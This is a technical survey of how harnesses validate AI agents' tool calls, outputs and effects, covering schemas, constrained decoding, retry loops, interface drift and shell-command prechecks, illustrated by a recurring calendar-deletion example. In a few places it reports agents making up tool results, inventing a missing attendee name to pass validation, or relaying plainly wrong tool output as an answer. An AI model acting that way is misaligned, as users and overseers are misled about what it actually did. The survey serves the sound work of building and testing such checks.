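# Output validation and regression detection for AI agent actions

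## What is checked, when, and against what

Output validation for AI agents means checking what an agent writes and does against a standard of correctness. Regression detection means looking for things that worked before a change and fail after it. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, has other software execute it, and reads the result before choosing again. People use agents to edit code, answer customers, query databases and manage calendars. Checks need to cover an agent's actions and their effects as well as its text, because an agent's mistake may already have deleted a file or sent an email by the time anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's mistake does little until a person acts on it.

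### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and executes its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which names a function and its arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before then. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the changed code on the user's machine. Checking only the final message therefore misses most of what the agent did.

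A step consists of one model output, the action it causes and the result returned. Vendors often say "turn" instead, but they disagree about its meaning. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a turn is a single round trip between model and tools, while in Bolin's account it is the whole exchange from the user's request to the reply.

A tool's definition usually includes a schema, a machine-readable description of a call's fields, types and permitted values. The schema for Codex's shell tool, for instance, requires a field named "command" that holds a list, and also allows a working directory and a time limit. A call can match this schema even if running the command is a bad idea. A validator is any program or model that accepts or rejects an output, an action or a state. Examples include a few lines of code that compare a call with its schema and a second language model that reads the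 call and gives an opinion.

### Four points for a check

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel this Wednesday's planning meeting and says she will tell people herself. The meeting is weekly, and some guests work at other companies. The harness can check the agent's work at four points.

An output check tests whether the text the model has just written parses as a tool call and fits the schema. An action check comes next, before the call runs. At that point the harness has the function name and arguments, and it can look up what the arguments refer to and whether the agent has permission. After the function has run, a state check directly inspects the system it acted on, such as a calendar. A run check examines the whole record after the agent has finished, including the closing message.

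Commercial toolkits already let developers run these checks. Anthropic's lets them attach hooks, which are pieces of their own code that run before a tool executes, after it returns, and when the agent finishes. If a hook rejects a tool call, the tool never runs. The model receives the rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The toolkit also has a separate error for a final output that still fails validation after the permitted number of retries.

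What a check can prevent depends on when it runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 38 studies of agent safety by when verification happens. Fifteen examined a complete plan before any of it ran, eight examined each action shortly before it ran, six examined the finished record, and the other nine had no definite moment. Checking the complete plan is safest in principle, since nothing irreversible has happened yet, but an agent that decides each action after reading the last result has no complete plan to check. Checking each action before it runs suits such an agent but cannot cover actions it has not yet chosen. Checking the finished record covers every action but comes too late to prevent any of them in that run. A state check between steps is too late to prevent the action just taken but can stop the next one.

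### What a check compares against

A format check needs only a schema, but the later checks need statements about the world, which come in three forms. A precondition must be true before an action may run: the event ID in the call belongs to this Wednesday's planning meeting. A postcondition must be true afterwards: that occurrence is now cancelled. An invariant must be true at every step: all other meetings stay as they were, and no guest receives an email. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of what agents have the authority to do, includes a written requirement for almost the same task. The agent must cancel one occurrence in a series of three and preserve the other occurrences, the recurrence itself and the permissions.

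The vocabulary for these checks comes from work on ordinary programs. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) uses P{Q}R to mean that if P (the precondition) is true before program Q starts, R (the postcondition) will be true when Q finishes. It also gives a rule for loops, that a condition preserved by every pass still holds after any number of passes. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) turned this into a contract between a routine and its caller. A broken precondition is the caller's bug, a broken postcondition is the routine's, and every routine open to callers must leave the invariant intact.

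Both men had in mind programs whose text determines their behaviour. Hoare begins from the premise that pure deduction from the text can, in principle, yield every consequence of running it. Nobody can deduce from a prompt what a language model will do, and the same prompt may produce one call today and another tomorrow. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, argue that classical contracts do not transfer directly for this reason, and work with a version in which a contract holds with some probability. They separate hard constraints, where a single violation is a breach, from soft ones, where the agent may recover. If C_hard(t) is the share of hard constraints satisfied at step t of a session that runs to step T, the agent must meet

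Pr[ C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T, given that the preconditions held at the start ] ≥ p.

Soft constraints have a tolerance δ and a recovery window of k steps. Whenever the share of soft constraints satisfied drops below 1 − δ, it must return to at least that level within k steps, again with probability at least p. Deleting the wrong meeting would naturally count as a hard violation, while a careless phrase in the closing message would be a soft one.

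*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) loosens postconditions in a similar way. It replaces the single expected result with a set of acceptable outcomes and measures how reliably the agent reaches one of them over repeated trials. If the user asks to cancel Wednesday's planning meeting and has two that day, the agent can either cancel the right one or ask which she means.

The checks also serve a different purpose for agents. For Meyer, a violated condition always reveals a bug, and checking conditions while the program runs is mainly a debugging aid that programmers can switch off in code they trust. An agent may violate the same condition on some runs and satisfy it on others, with no line of code to repair. The checks therefore have to stay on in daily use, and Song enforces invariants outside the model for the same reason. Meyer also warns that when processes share data, the state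 can change between the test of a precondition and the call that relied on it. This applies to calendars, which several people edit at once.

### One meeting, four faults

In Google's calendar service, a weekly series is one event with its own ID, and each occurrence is another event with a different ID and a field that identifies the parent series, according to Google's *Recurring events*. The delete function, documented in Google's *Events*, takes a calendar ID and an event ID, both plain strings, and an optional setting for which guests to notify. The agent's call can go wrong in four ways, and the checks differ in which of these they catch.

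| Fault | Output check | Action check | State check | Run check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The call has no event ID | Catches it | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The call names a different meeting | Misses it | Catches it, given a lookup of the ID and the intended date | Catches it after the deletion, given the intended date | As for the state check |
| The call names the whole series | Misses it | Catches it, given a lookup of the ID | Catches it after the deletion | Catches it after the deletion |
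| The right occurrence goes, but guests at other companies get an email | Misses it | Catches it, given a rule on notifications | Misses it if it reads only the calendar | Catches it in the record of calls, after the email has gone |

Malformed calls are easy to catch. The event ID is required and the notification setting has three permitted values, so a validator rejects a call that omits the ID or uses any other value for the setting. Constrained decoding, which limits the model to outputs that fit the schema, can prevent such calls. But the schema accepts any string as an event ID, so it can't detect a wrong one.

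Agents sometimes pick the wrong targets. *ASPERA* (2025), a simulated environment for testing assistants, records a case in which the user asked the agent to cancel all meetings on Wednesday of next week, and it cancelled those on Wednesday of the current week. Every ID in such a call can be genuine and every meeting can belong to the user, so to catch the error a validator has to look up the date of each meeting and compare it with the date the user meant. The validator must also interpret "Wednesday next week" itself, and it can get that wrong too.

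It is easy to delete a whole recurring series when trying to cancel one meeting. When a program lists a calendar's events, Google's service by default returns the series but not its ordinary occurrences, so the ID the program receives is the one that deletes everything. In the forum thread *Delete one of the recurring meetings* (2023), a user of a command-line tool wanted to cancel one Wednesday meeting and found that his command removed them all. The reply explained that each occurrence has its own ID, which is the series ID with a date and time attached. In Macro's *DeleteCalendarEvent*, a calendar tool for agents, the setting for how much to delete defaults to "all", so a call that omits it removes the whole series, and the tool notifies the attendees immediately. Permissions don't prevent the mistake, because Google's deletion function requires the same authorisation for a series as for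 one occurrence. An action check can still stop the call with a single lookup that tests whether the event has a parent series, since every occurrence has one.

In the last fault, the agent deletes the right occurrence but sets notifications to "all". The calendar ends up as the user wanted, so a test that checks only the goal passes the run. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorised side effects in 12.8% of the runs that met their goal. A run check can also reveal a detour that isn't visible in the final state. For example, an agent might delete the whole series, notice the mistake and create a new series with the same title and times. The calendar would look right again, but the record would show a deletion, a new event ID and perhaps two rounds of email.

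### Silent failures, and who supplies the verdict

Three of these four faults are silent failures, actions that have the wrong effect but raise no error. The calendar service deleted the event with the given ID, as documented, so in Meyer's terms the routine honoured its contract. The contract that was broken is between the agent and the user, and the service never received it. The harness can't detect the mistake from the service's reply, because a successful deletion returns an empty body. Google's alternative, marking the occurrence as cancelled and saving it, returns the updated event, which the harness can use for comparison.

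Several authors also use the same term for cases where a tool gives the agent bad information. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, follows earlier work in applying the term to tool output that fits its schema and raises no exception but is still wrong. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) sets three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the returned information is insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the limitation. A calendar search that returns only the first page of results would qualify if the agent concluded from it that no planning meeting exists.

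Warning an agent about such a failure may not stop it from giving a wrong answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that attaching a warning to a suspect result left the share of wrong answers close to the 74.0% of an agent with no protection. The agents' stated confidence fell and many of them mentioned the warning, but by default they still gave a number. When the harness withheld the suspect value, 1.7% of answers were wrong, because the agents declined to answer rather than because they found the right value. This is a drawback when the user needs an answer.

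All these verdicts require an oracle, a source of correct judgements on results, such as a test, a reference answer or a person. For the planning meeting, the oracle is the user, who sometimes has not decided yet. *MobileWorld* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, includes a request to "remove a few events" from a full day. The agent has to ask whether to delete one occurrence of a meeting or the entire series, and there is no correct state to check against until the user replies.

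A validator misses an error when it accepts something that is wrong according to the oracle, and it raises a false alarm when it rejects something that is correct. A rule that blocks every deletion of a series would have kept this user's Wednesday events, but it would raise a false alarm for the next user, who wants to delete a series because the project has ended. The miss rate is the share of wrong items that the validator accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it rejects. A validator that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

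### Two meanings of regression

A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. With agents, the change can be one the agent makes or one people make to the agent.

In the first case, the agent breaks something in its environment. For example, a planning meeting that was on the calendar before the run is missing afterwards. More typically, a coding agent fixes one function and breaks another. To find such damage, a developer compares the environment before and after the agent's change, usually by running the same tests on both versions. If the tests are stable, one comparison is enough to show whether the change broke anything they cover.

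In the second, the agent itself gets worse. A request that removed one Wednesday from a series last month now removes the whole series. Song lists the usual causes: a provider retires a model version, someone edits the prompt to fix a single case, an upstream data source changes its schema, or a policy owner revises a rule. Most of these changes come from outside the team that runs the agent, and the team's own code may not have changed. An average score can hide the decline. In one of Song's examples, a new release raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91%, but the agent does 4% worse on a compliance rule, such as the one against leaking personal data.

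One bad run after an update is weak evidence of a regression, since the old version may sometimes have deleted a series too. Testers have to run both versions many times on the same tasks and compare how often each fails.

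## Checking and enforcing the format of an output

A harness can check a finished output and, if it is malformed, reject it or return the error to the model and ask for another attempt. It can also restrict what the model can write during generation, which prevents most malformed outputs. Many systems combine these methods because none of them covers every rule.

### Parsing and validation

Models usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. The harness first parses the text, which fails if a bracket is missing or if the model puts a sentence of explanation before the JSON. The validator then compares the parsed call with the schema. The schema below is adapted from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which used the original to test small models on calendar requests. This version is shorter and adds a notification setting like Google's.

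```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["date", "duration_minutes", "attendee"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "attendee": {"type": "string"},
    "duration_minutes": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    "date": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d{2}-\\d{2}$"},
    "notify": {"enum": ["all", "externalOnly", "none"]}
  }
}
```

Suppose an agent tries to book a half-hour meeting with this call:

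```json
{"date": "2026-12-09", "duration_minutes": "30", "notify": "guests", "room": "4B"}
```

The common Python validator jsonschema reports four errors:

```
'attendee' is a required property
'30' is not of type 'integer'
'guests' is not one of ['all', 'externalOnly', 'none']
Additional properties are not allowed ('room' was unexpected)
```

A duration of 0 would also fail because it is below the minimum. The date passes, but 2026-99-99 would too, because the pattern only checks for digits and hyphens. Similarly, a schema that accepts any string as a shell command does not validate the command's syntax, which needs a separate check.

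Validators differ in how strict they are. Pydantic, another Python library, by default converts the text "30" to the number 30 and ignores unknown fields, so it would raise only two of these four errors. The tool-calling framework in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (Zhe, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also drops unknown fields. This lets a call run when its only fault is a stray field, but it can also change what the call does. If an agent misspelled the field that sets how much to delete in Macro's calendar tool and the harness dropped it, the call would pass validation and the tool would delete the whole series by default.

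### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities just before the pick. A program tracks the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is known as masking, and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. In slightly simplified form, the rule that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give is

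P_C(s | text so far) = P(s | text so far) / Z if token s is permitted, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. With the schema above, the model can't open a quotation mark after "duration_minutes" and its colon, because a valid value has to begin with a digit from 1 to 9. A model that would have written "30" as text has to write the number 30.

Outlines, a widely used tool, tracks the format with a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. XGrammar instead compiles a grammar and keeps a stack of the brackets still open. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) timed both on five small models. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed most of the models by less than 4%. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, and 19.5 seconds at worst, and slowed four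 of the five models by 9–13%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Luv Verma, 2026) had predicted that constraints would at least halve a server's throughput when it handles eight or more requests at once. The measured slowdown was a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

Outputs still need validation after constrained decoding. Amit Verma (2026) points out in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that constrained decoding can't enforce rules that developers write as code, such as a check that two fields agree, and that support for schema features varies between tools. A length limit can also cut an output off before its closing bracket.

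### How masking distorts the answer

Suppose a user asks for a one-hour meeting. The model starts the duration field with "1" with probability 0.9 and with "60" with probability 0.1. Without format enforcement, it would complete a valid value only 1% of the time after "1", because it nearly always continues with "hour", and 90% of the time after "60", because it usually stops there.

The mask allows both openings, since 1 and 60 are both whole numbers, so it doesn't change their probabilities and the model begins with "1" 90% of the time. The mask blocks "hour" only after the model has written "1". If we assume for simplicity that the number ends there, the harness now has a valid request for a one-minute meeting.

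Suppose instead that the harness could sample from the model's own outputs, keeping only the valid ones. The weight of each opening would then be its probability times its chance of a valid finish: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "1" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "60". The share of "60" would be 0.09 / 0.099, or about 91%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general rule:

p(token | text, valid finish) = p(token | text) × h(text + token) / h(text),

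where h is the probability that the unconstrained model goes on to finish validly. Masking in effect replaces h with a yes-or-no test of whether a valid finish is possible at all.

| Method | Right (60) | Valid but wrong (1) | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no constraint | 9% | 0.9% | 90.1% |
| One attempt, with masking | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Resampling until valid | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

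Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the right answer compared with a single unconstrained attempt, if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the right answer is valid. The example is consistent with their theorem, since the probability of the right answer rises from 9% to 10%. But masking also replaces a formatting error, which any parser would detect, with a wrong answer in a valid format, which a parser can't detect.

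The distortion can be large even when the model has no preference for invalid text. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a grammar for strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 may only continue with 0. Seventeen strings are valid, so a model that gives every string the same probability should produce 00000 one time in 17. Under masking it produces 00000 half the time, because half of its strings start with 0 and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to committing to an opening whose most likely continuations are errors.

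Ideally, a constraint leaves the relative odds of any two valid outputs unchanged (*AdapTrack*, 2025). This is hard to achieve because h depends on every possible continuation, and *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact calculation generally impractical. It instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for whole outputs. The simplest faithful method is to generate freely, discard invalid outputs and try again, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that this can take any number of attempts. The one-hour meeting would need about ten attempts on average, and a harness that allowed four would get a valid output only about a third of the time.

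These numbers are deliberately extreme. If a model almost always writes valid output, h is close to 1 for every likely opening and masking changes little. The distortion matters most for models that often break the format, which are also the models developers most want to constrain.

### Returning the error and retrying

A retry that includes the validator's error message gives the model information about what was wrong, which resampling from the same prompt does not. Amit Verma measured how well such retries work for nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, without constrained decoding. In each run, the model listed the entities in a question, gathered facts about them, and then answered the question. The prompt stated a schema for each of these three stages, and the harness allowed up to three retries with the error appended.

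Of 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed validation. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for most of the failures, with a failure rate of 66.1%, while the other models ranged from 3.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 21.4% (Claude Sonnet 5). With retries, 948 of 973 runs completed all three stages, but Haiku needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, where three would have been enough without errors.

The most common failure, at 60.5%, was a markdown code fence around the JSON, which makes strict parsing fail. Text over a length limit made up 23.4%, and identifiers that broke a required pattern made up 11.2%. In another 3.4%, the model returned the schema itself instead of an answer. Missing fields, the standard example of a schema error, were never the main cause.

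Of the schema's own rules, models most often broke length limits and identifier patterns, and sometimes the schema needed fixing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly went slightly over limits of 250 and 400 characters. When Verma checked the same stored outputs against looser limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. A GPT-5.6 model wrote "888_7th_avenue" as the identifier for an entity named after a street address, but the pattern required a letter at the start. An identifier such as "building_888_7th_avenue" would have been valid, but the schema had no instructions for constructing one.

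An error message can also hide the real problem. After Verma removed the fences, only 48.0% of the fenced outputs passed validation, and most of the others were too long. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts had fences, so the model received a parsing error with no information about length. Retries fixed 451 of them. The other 24 ended with a length violation, and each first attempt had already exceeded the same limit. In 23 of the 24, the model received the length error only once before it ran out of retries. Having the harness strip the fence first and report the underlying error seems an obvious improvement, but Verma did not test this.

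Some repairs don't need the model. Zhe and colleagues' harness first tries fixed edits, such as deleting an unexpected field, and uses the model only if those fail. It validates each repaired call again and allows at most five repairs per task. It also keeps failed calls out of the main conversation, where they could confuse later steps. With Qwen2.5-7B, removing the repair module lowered the share of solved tasks on all three test sets where they tested its removal.

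Validation can also help a model choose between tools. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) split a long list of tools into small groups and have the model attempt a call from each. They discard the calls that fail the schema, then ask the model again, showing it only the tools whose calls passed. With 20 candidate tools, average accuracy rose from 29.5% to 54.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 45.0% to 56.5% for the 3B version. The method requires several model calls for each tool call.

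A retry loop stops at the first valid output, even if that output is incorrect. For example, if validation fails because "attendee" is missing and the user never named anyone, the model can end the loop by inventing a name.

### Valid calls that are wrong

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is a benchmark that compares a model's tool call with the expected function and arguments. Luv Verma ran three open models on it with and without a schema constraint. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time even without the constraint, and adding it left their correctness scores unchanged at about 55%. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised validity from 84.5% to 100%, but correctness only from 52.0% to 57.5%. The gain in correctness probably came from calls that had the right function and arguments but that the parser could not read.

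A schema for the arguments does not prevent an agent from making a call when it should make none. The benchmark also includes requests that none of the available tools can serve. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of these cases, Llama in 79.0%, and Mistral in only 46.0%.

How much constrained decoding helps depends on what was wrong with the output. Chavan scored format and content separately on 14 tasks, using models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Format validity ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models without constrained decoding, and was 100% for every model with it. Content scores improved too, from 0.771 to 0.986 for Llama-3.2-1B with XGrammar, but not always to a perfect score. When a model had read a receipt correctly but written the prices as text, the constraint corrected the output completely. On a task that called for a web search and then an email, the constraint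 didn't help Qwen3-0.6B, which still made only the search call, because the schema required at least one call, not both. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Enforcing an output format made some small models less accurate. Ray gave three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters a set of short reasoning problems, and compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that had room only for the answer. The schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were both valid and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers given without the schema were in malformed JSON. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and a harness that checks only validity would have accepted all of them.

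Ray also ran a calendar test, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote valid calls for all 200 requests in both conditions, so parsing did not affect the results. When the prompt asked for JSON, 91.5% of the calls were correct, but when the decoder enforced the schema, only 48.0% were. Of the 104 failures under the schema, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one, the user asked for 30 minutes with Leo and the model booked 180. Ray does not trace the cause, but masking distortion could make a number start out as one value and end as another. A maximum of 120 minutes in the schema would have stopped this call, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever somebody wants a three-hour workshop.

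Larger models also produce output that fits the schema but contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on extracting facts from documents into a given schema. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, met the schema 99.3% of the time but got every value right in only 46.9% of its answers. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. One answer fitted the schema but gave "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". These figures overstate the number of harmful mistakes, because the scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American". The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

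A second model can catch some of these errors before the call runs. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that checks calls against the schema with fixed rules and uses a helper model to judge whether each value makes sense. For example, if a stock-price tool expects a ticker symbol such as "AAPL", "Apple Inc." is a valid string but the wrong value. On one set of single calls, the rules caught every format error, while three different helper models each caught 63–71% of the errors in meaning. None of the three rejected a correct argument.

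### Following one wrong argument to the final answer

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tests how often agents notice a bad tool call from its result and correct it. The test harness intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema, such as changing London to Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The tool then ran with the wrong value and the agent carried on. Each altered run was paired with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task. The tools were simulated, so a program could work out the right answer and compare it with the agent's.

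Over 1,085 pairs and seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. These figures include many runs in which no altered call took effect, because the agent called no tool or its calls failed validation. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This subset is the closest match to a silent failure in practice, but it is not a random sample, because Gurram selected it by what happened after the alteration.

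The agents often failed to recover. Of the 516 tasks they completed correctly without the alteration, they failed 286 with it. In 157 of these failures, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument, although in 152 of the 157 it had originally written the correct argument. The tool's reply showed the problem, for example by giving the weather for a different city, but the agent usually reported that result anyway.

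Two models appeared to be immune because they rarely made a valid tool call. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no tool call in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and often made up a result instead, so there was rarely anything to alter. GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote calls that failed validation or made none. This was partly because the harness's prompt did not show the tools' schemas, and the harness ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same output contained a call that had not run yet. The tested models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are also older, and newer agents with better harnesses may recover more often.

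The measured harm depends heavily on the oracle used to judge the answers. When three language models voted on whether the answers were right, using only a description of each task, they put the harm at 2.5 points instead of 22.0. Without knowing the correct temperature in London, for example, a judge can't tell that an answer contains Manchester's.

### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

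Researchers disagree about whether requiring a model to write in a fixed format makes it reason worse. They have tested different models, and some only ask for the format in the prompt, while others enforce it with a mask.

| Study | Models | Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | JSON requested in the prompt, against free text | About 0 for Sonnet; −36.2 points for Haiku, −12.2 for GPT-4o, −28.0 for GPT-4o-mini |
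| Luv Verma | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B | Request and mask measured separately | Request: +4.2, +5.7, −3.4 points; mask: −1.2, −4.4, −25.3 |
| Ray | Qwen2.5 at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B; SmolLM2-1.7B | Answer-only schema with a mask, against JSON requested in the prompt | −11.9, −20.0 and −15.3 points for Qwen2.5; a gain for SmolLM2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eleven open models from 1.7B to 32B | Mask against no mask, with the same prompt and format | Equal or better |

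*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that how much a required format lowers accuracy depends on how much capacity the task leaves over. JSON made little difference to any of the four models on easy arithmetic problems, and the large losses came on hard competition mathematics. The JSON prompt was much longer than the plain one, so Fan also tested a prompt that asked for the same details in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 88.7% with the plain prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON, so length alone does not explain the drop. Stronger models may also lose accuracy when the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on the AIME mathematics competition, though the difference is only seven answers out of 133.

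Some of the reported harm comes from answers being cut off at the token limit. This largely explains Haiku's loss, but GPT-4o-mini's remained even with four times the limit. The limit can also lower free-text scores. In Luv Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B's free-text accuracy was 27%, when it is normally about 92%, because the model's long reasoning had hit the limit. Verma switched thinking mode off for the final measurements, so they don't show how much a mask lowers the accuracy of a model that thinks first.

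The sharpest disagreement is over whether masking itself does harm. Luv Verma attributes most of the damage to the mask and almost none to requesting the format. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the damage to prompts and formats that differ between conditions, and find that the mask does no harm once these match. Their theorem holds the model's reasoning fixed, and all the methods they test let the model reason before it answers. Both results could be right if the damage occurs when a grammar leaves the model no room to write out its reasoning. Neither study isolates this effect for Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 25.3-point loss.

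When Fan let models reason in free text first and then convert the result to JSON, Haiku regained about 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini about 87%. In Ray's smaller trial with four models, 40.7% of answers were right with this order, compared with 26.8% with the answer-only schema. A harness that forces a tool call at once leaves no room for this reasoning. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard problems in free text but only 10% when it had to submit its answer as a function call, because it wrote the arguments without any working. A harness can avoid this by letting the model write or think before each call.

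Constraints sometimes help small models. SmolLM2 gained because it was so bad at writing JSON unaided that the mask fixed more answers than it broke. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints helped Gemma-2-2B more than Qwen-2.5-32B when the constraints closely matched the target programming language. A developer can test whether a constraint helps a particular model and schema by running the same tasks with and without it and counting both valid and correct calls.

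### Tools whose schema changes

Tools change after developers have connected an agent to them. A provider renames a parameter, leaves an outdated example in the documentation or adds a tool that resembles an existing one. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) call this interface drift in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. They built a layer around the model that validates each call against the current schema. If the call names no tool, the layer prompts the model to choose again from the visible ones. If the call is invalid, the layer gives the model the task, the tool's definition, the failed call and the list of errors, and allows one attempt to repair the call.

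They tested the layer mainly on Qwen3.5-9B, with changes they designed themselves. After the changes, the repair layer raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, and from 71.7% to 81.3% on 300 tasks based on group conversations. It recovered 33 of the 45 calls the changes had broken in the first set and 19 of 22 in the second, and broke none that were still correct. It also fixed some calls the model got wrong even before the changes, so not all of the gain is recovery from drift.

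Most of the improvement came from the error report. Rerunning the same prompt gave 61.0% and 72.7%, and telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tools gave 62.5% and 75.3%. The layer intervened on 32% of the leaderboard tasks and 16% of the others, and used 47% and 33% more tokens. In a timed rerun of the leaderboard tasks, it added about 3.5 seconds per task to calls that took about nine seconds.

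On the conversation tasks, renaming and reordering parameters lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, outdated or promotional descriptions lowered it by 1.3, and one extra tool with an overlapping description lowered it by 4.7. Choosing the wrong one of two similar tools can also produce a valid call, which a format validator would miss. In this test, however, the validator could detect most of the broken calls, since all 45 in the first set and 20 of the 22 in the second were invalid or incomplete.

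The layer worked less well with other models. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool's name and failed to supply one when asked, so the layer recovered only 1 of its 11 broken calls. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points to the changes, and the gain from repair was too small to distinguish from chance. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their changes with 11 entries in the change logs of Notion and Stripe, nine had a close counterpart and two were larger redesigns that they had not tried to imitate. Their changes also left every tool's behaviour the same. If a provider switched a duration field from minutes to hours but kept it as a plain whole number, every old call would still pass validation and nothing would trigger the repair layer.

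## Checking a single action before it runs

An action that fits its schema can still be impossible to carry out, or can take effect in the wrong place. A harness can often detect this beforehand by comparing the action with the system it would change. For example, it can check whether a shell command names an installed program, or whether the text an edit would replace is still in the file. These checks are ordinary deterministic code and can run in milliseconds.

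*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes in its tests on shell commands and code edits. An action succeeds if it has the intended effect. It fails cleanly if the harness refuses it or it changes nothing, because the agent then gets an error and can try again. It fails silently if it changes something but doesn't have the intended effect. Althoubi specified the correct result of each action before running anything, so a program could count the silent failures directly.

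### Shell commands

The test set starts with 1,986 valid commands from tldr, a public collection of example commands. Althoubi altered commands to make 1,986 invalid examples of each of four kinds: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long flag and an invalid short flag. The full set has 9,930 commands for 482 programs.

The validator checks the command's syntax with `bash -n`, which parses the command without running it, and looks for the program with `which`. It then compares each flag with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. For about 9% of programs, it can't extract any flags, so it lets the command through without checking them.

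| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and long flags | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Syntax, program and all flags | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, abstaining on ambiguous flags | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false alarms came from real flags that were missing from the extracted lists. About 30% of them involved flags with one dash and several letters, which are ambiguous because `-rn` in `grep -rn` is two flags, while `-name` in `find -name` is one. Abstaining on these lowered the false alarm rate to 7.0%. It missed no additional errors, but only because none of the invalid commands had a flag of this form. If an agent invented one, the validator would let it through.

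The test also overstates the validator's performance in other ways. Althoubi used the same tools as the validator to confirm that commands were invalid, so the design guaranteed a perfect score on missing programs and broken syntax. Four fifths of the commands were invalid, far more than a competent agent would produce. If 5% were invalid and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about two thirds of the alarms from the full set of checks would be false.

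The median check took 2.55 milliseconds, after a one-time extraction of each program's flags that could take nearly three seconds. The shell would have reported many of these errors itself, with a message such as "command not found". Checking first helps most when one line contains several commands. If an agent writes `rm -r build && mkae all`, the shell deletes the directory before it reports that `mkae` doesn't exist.

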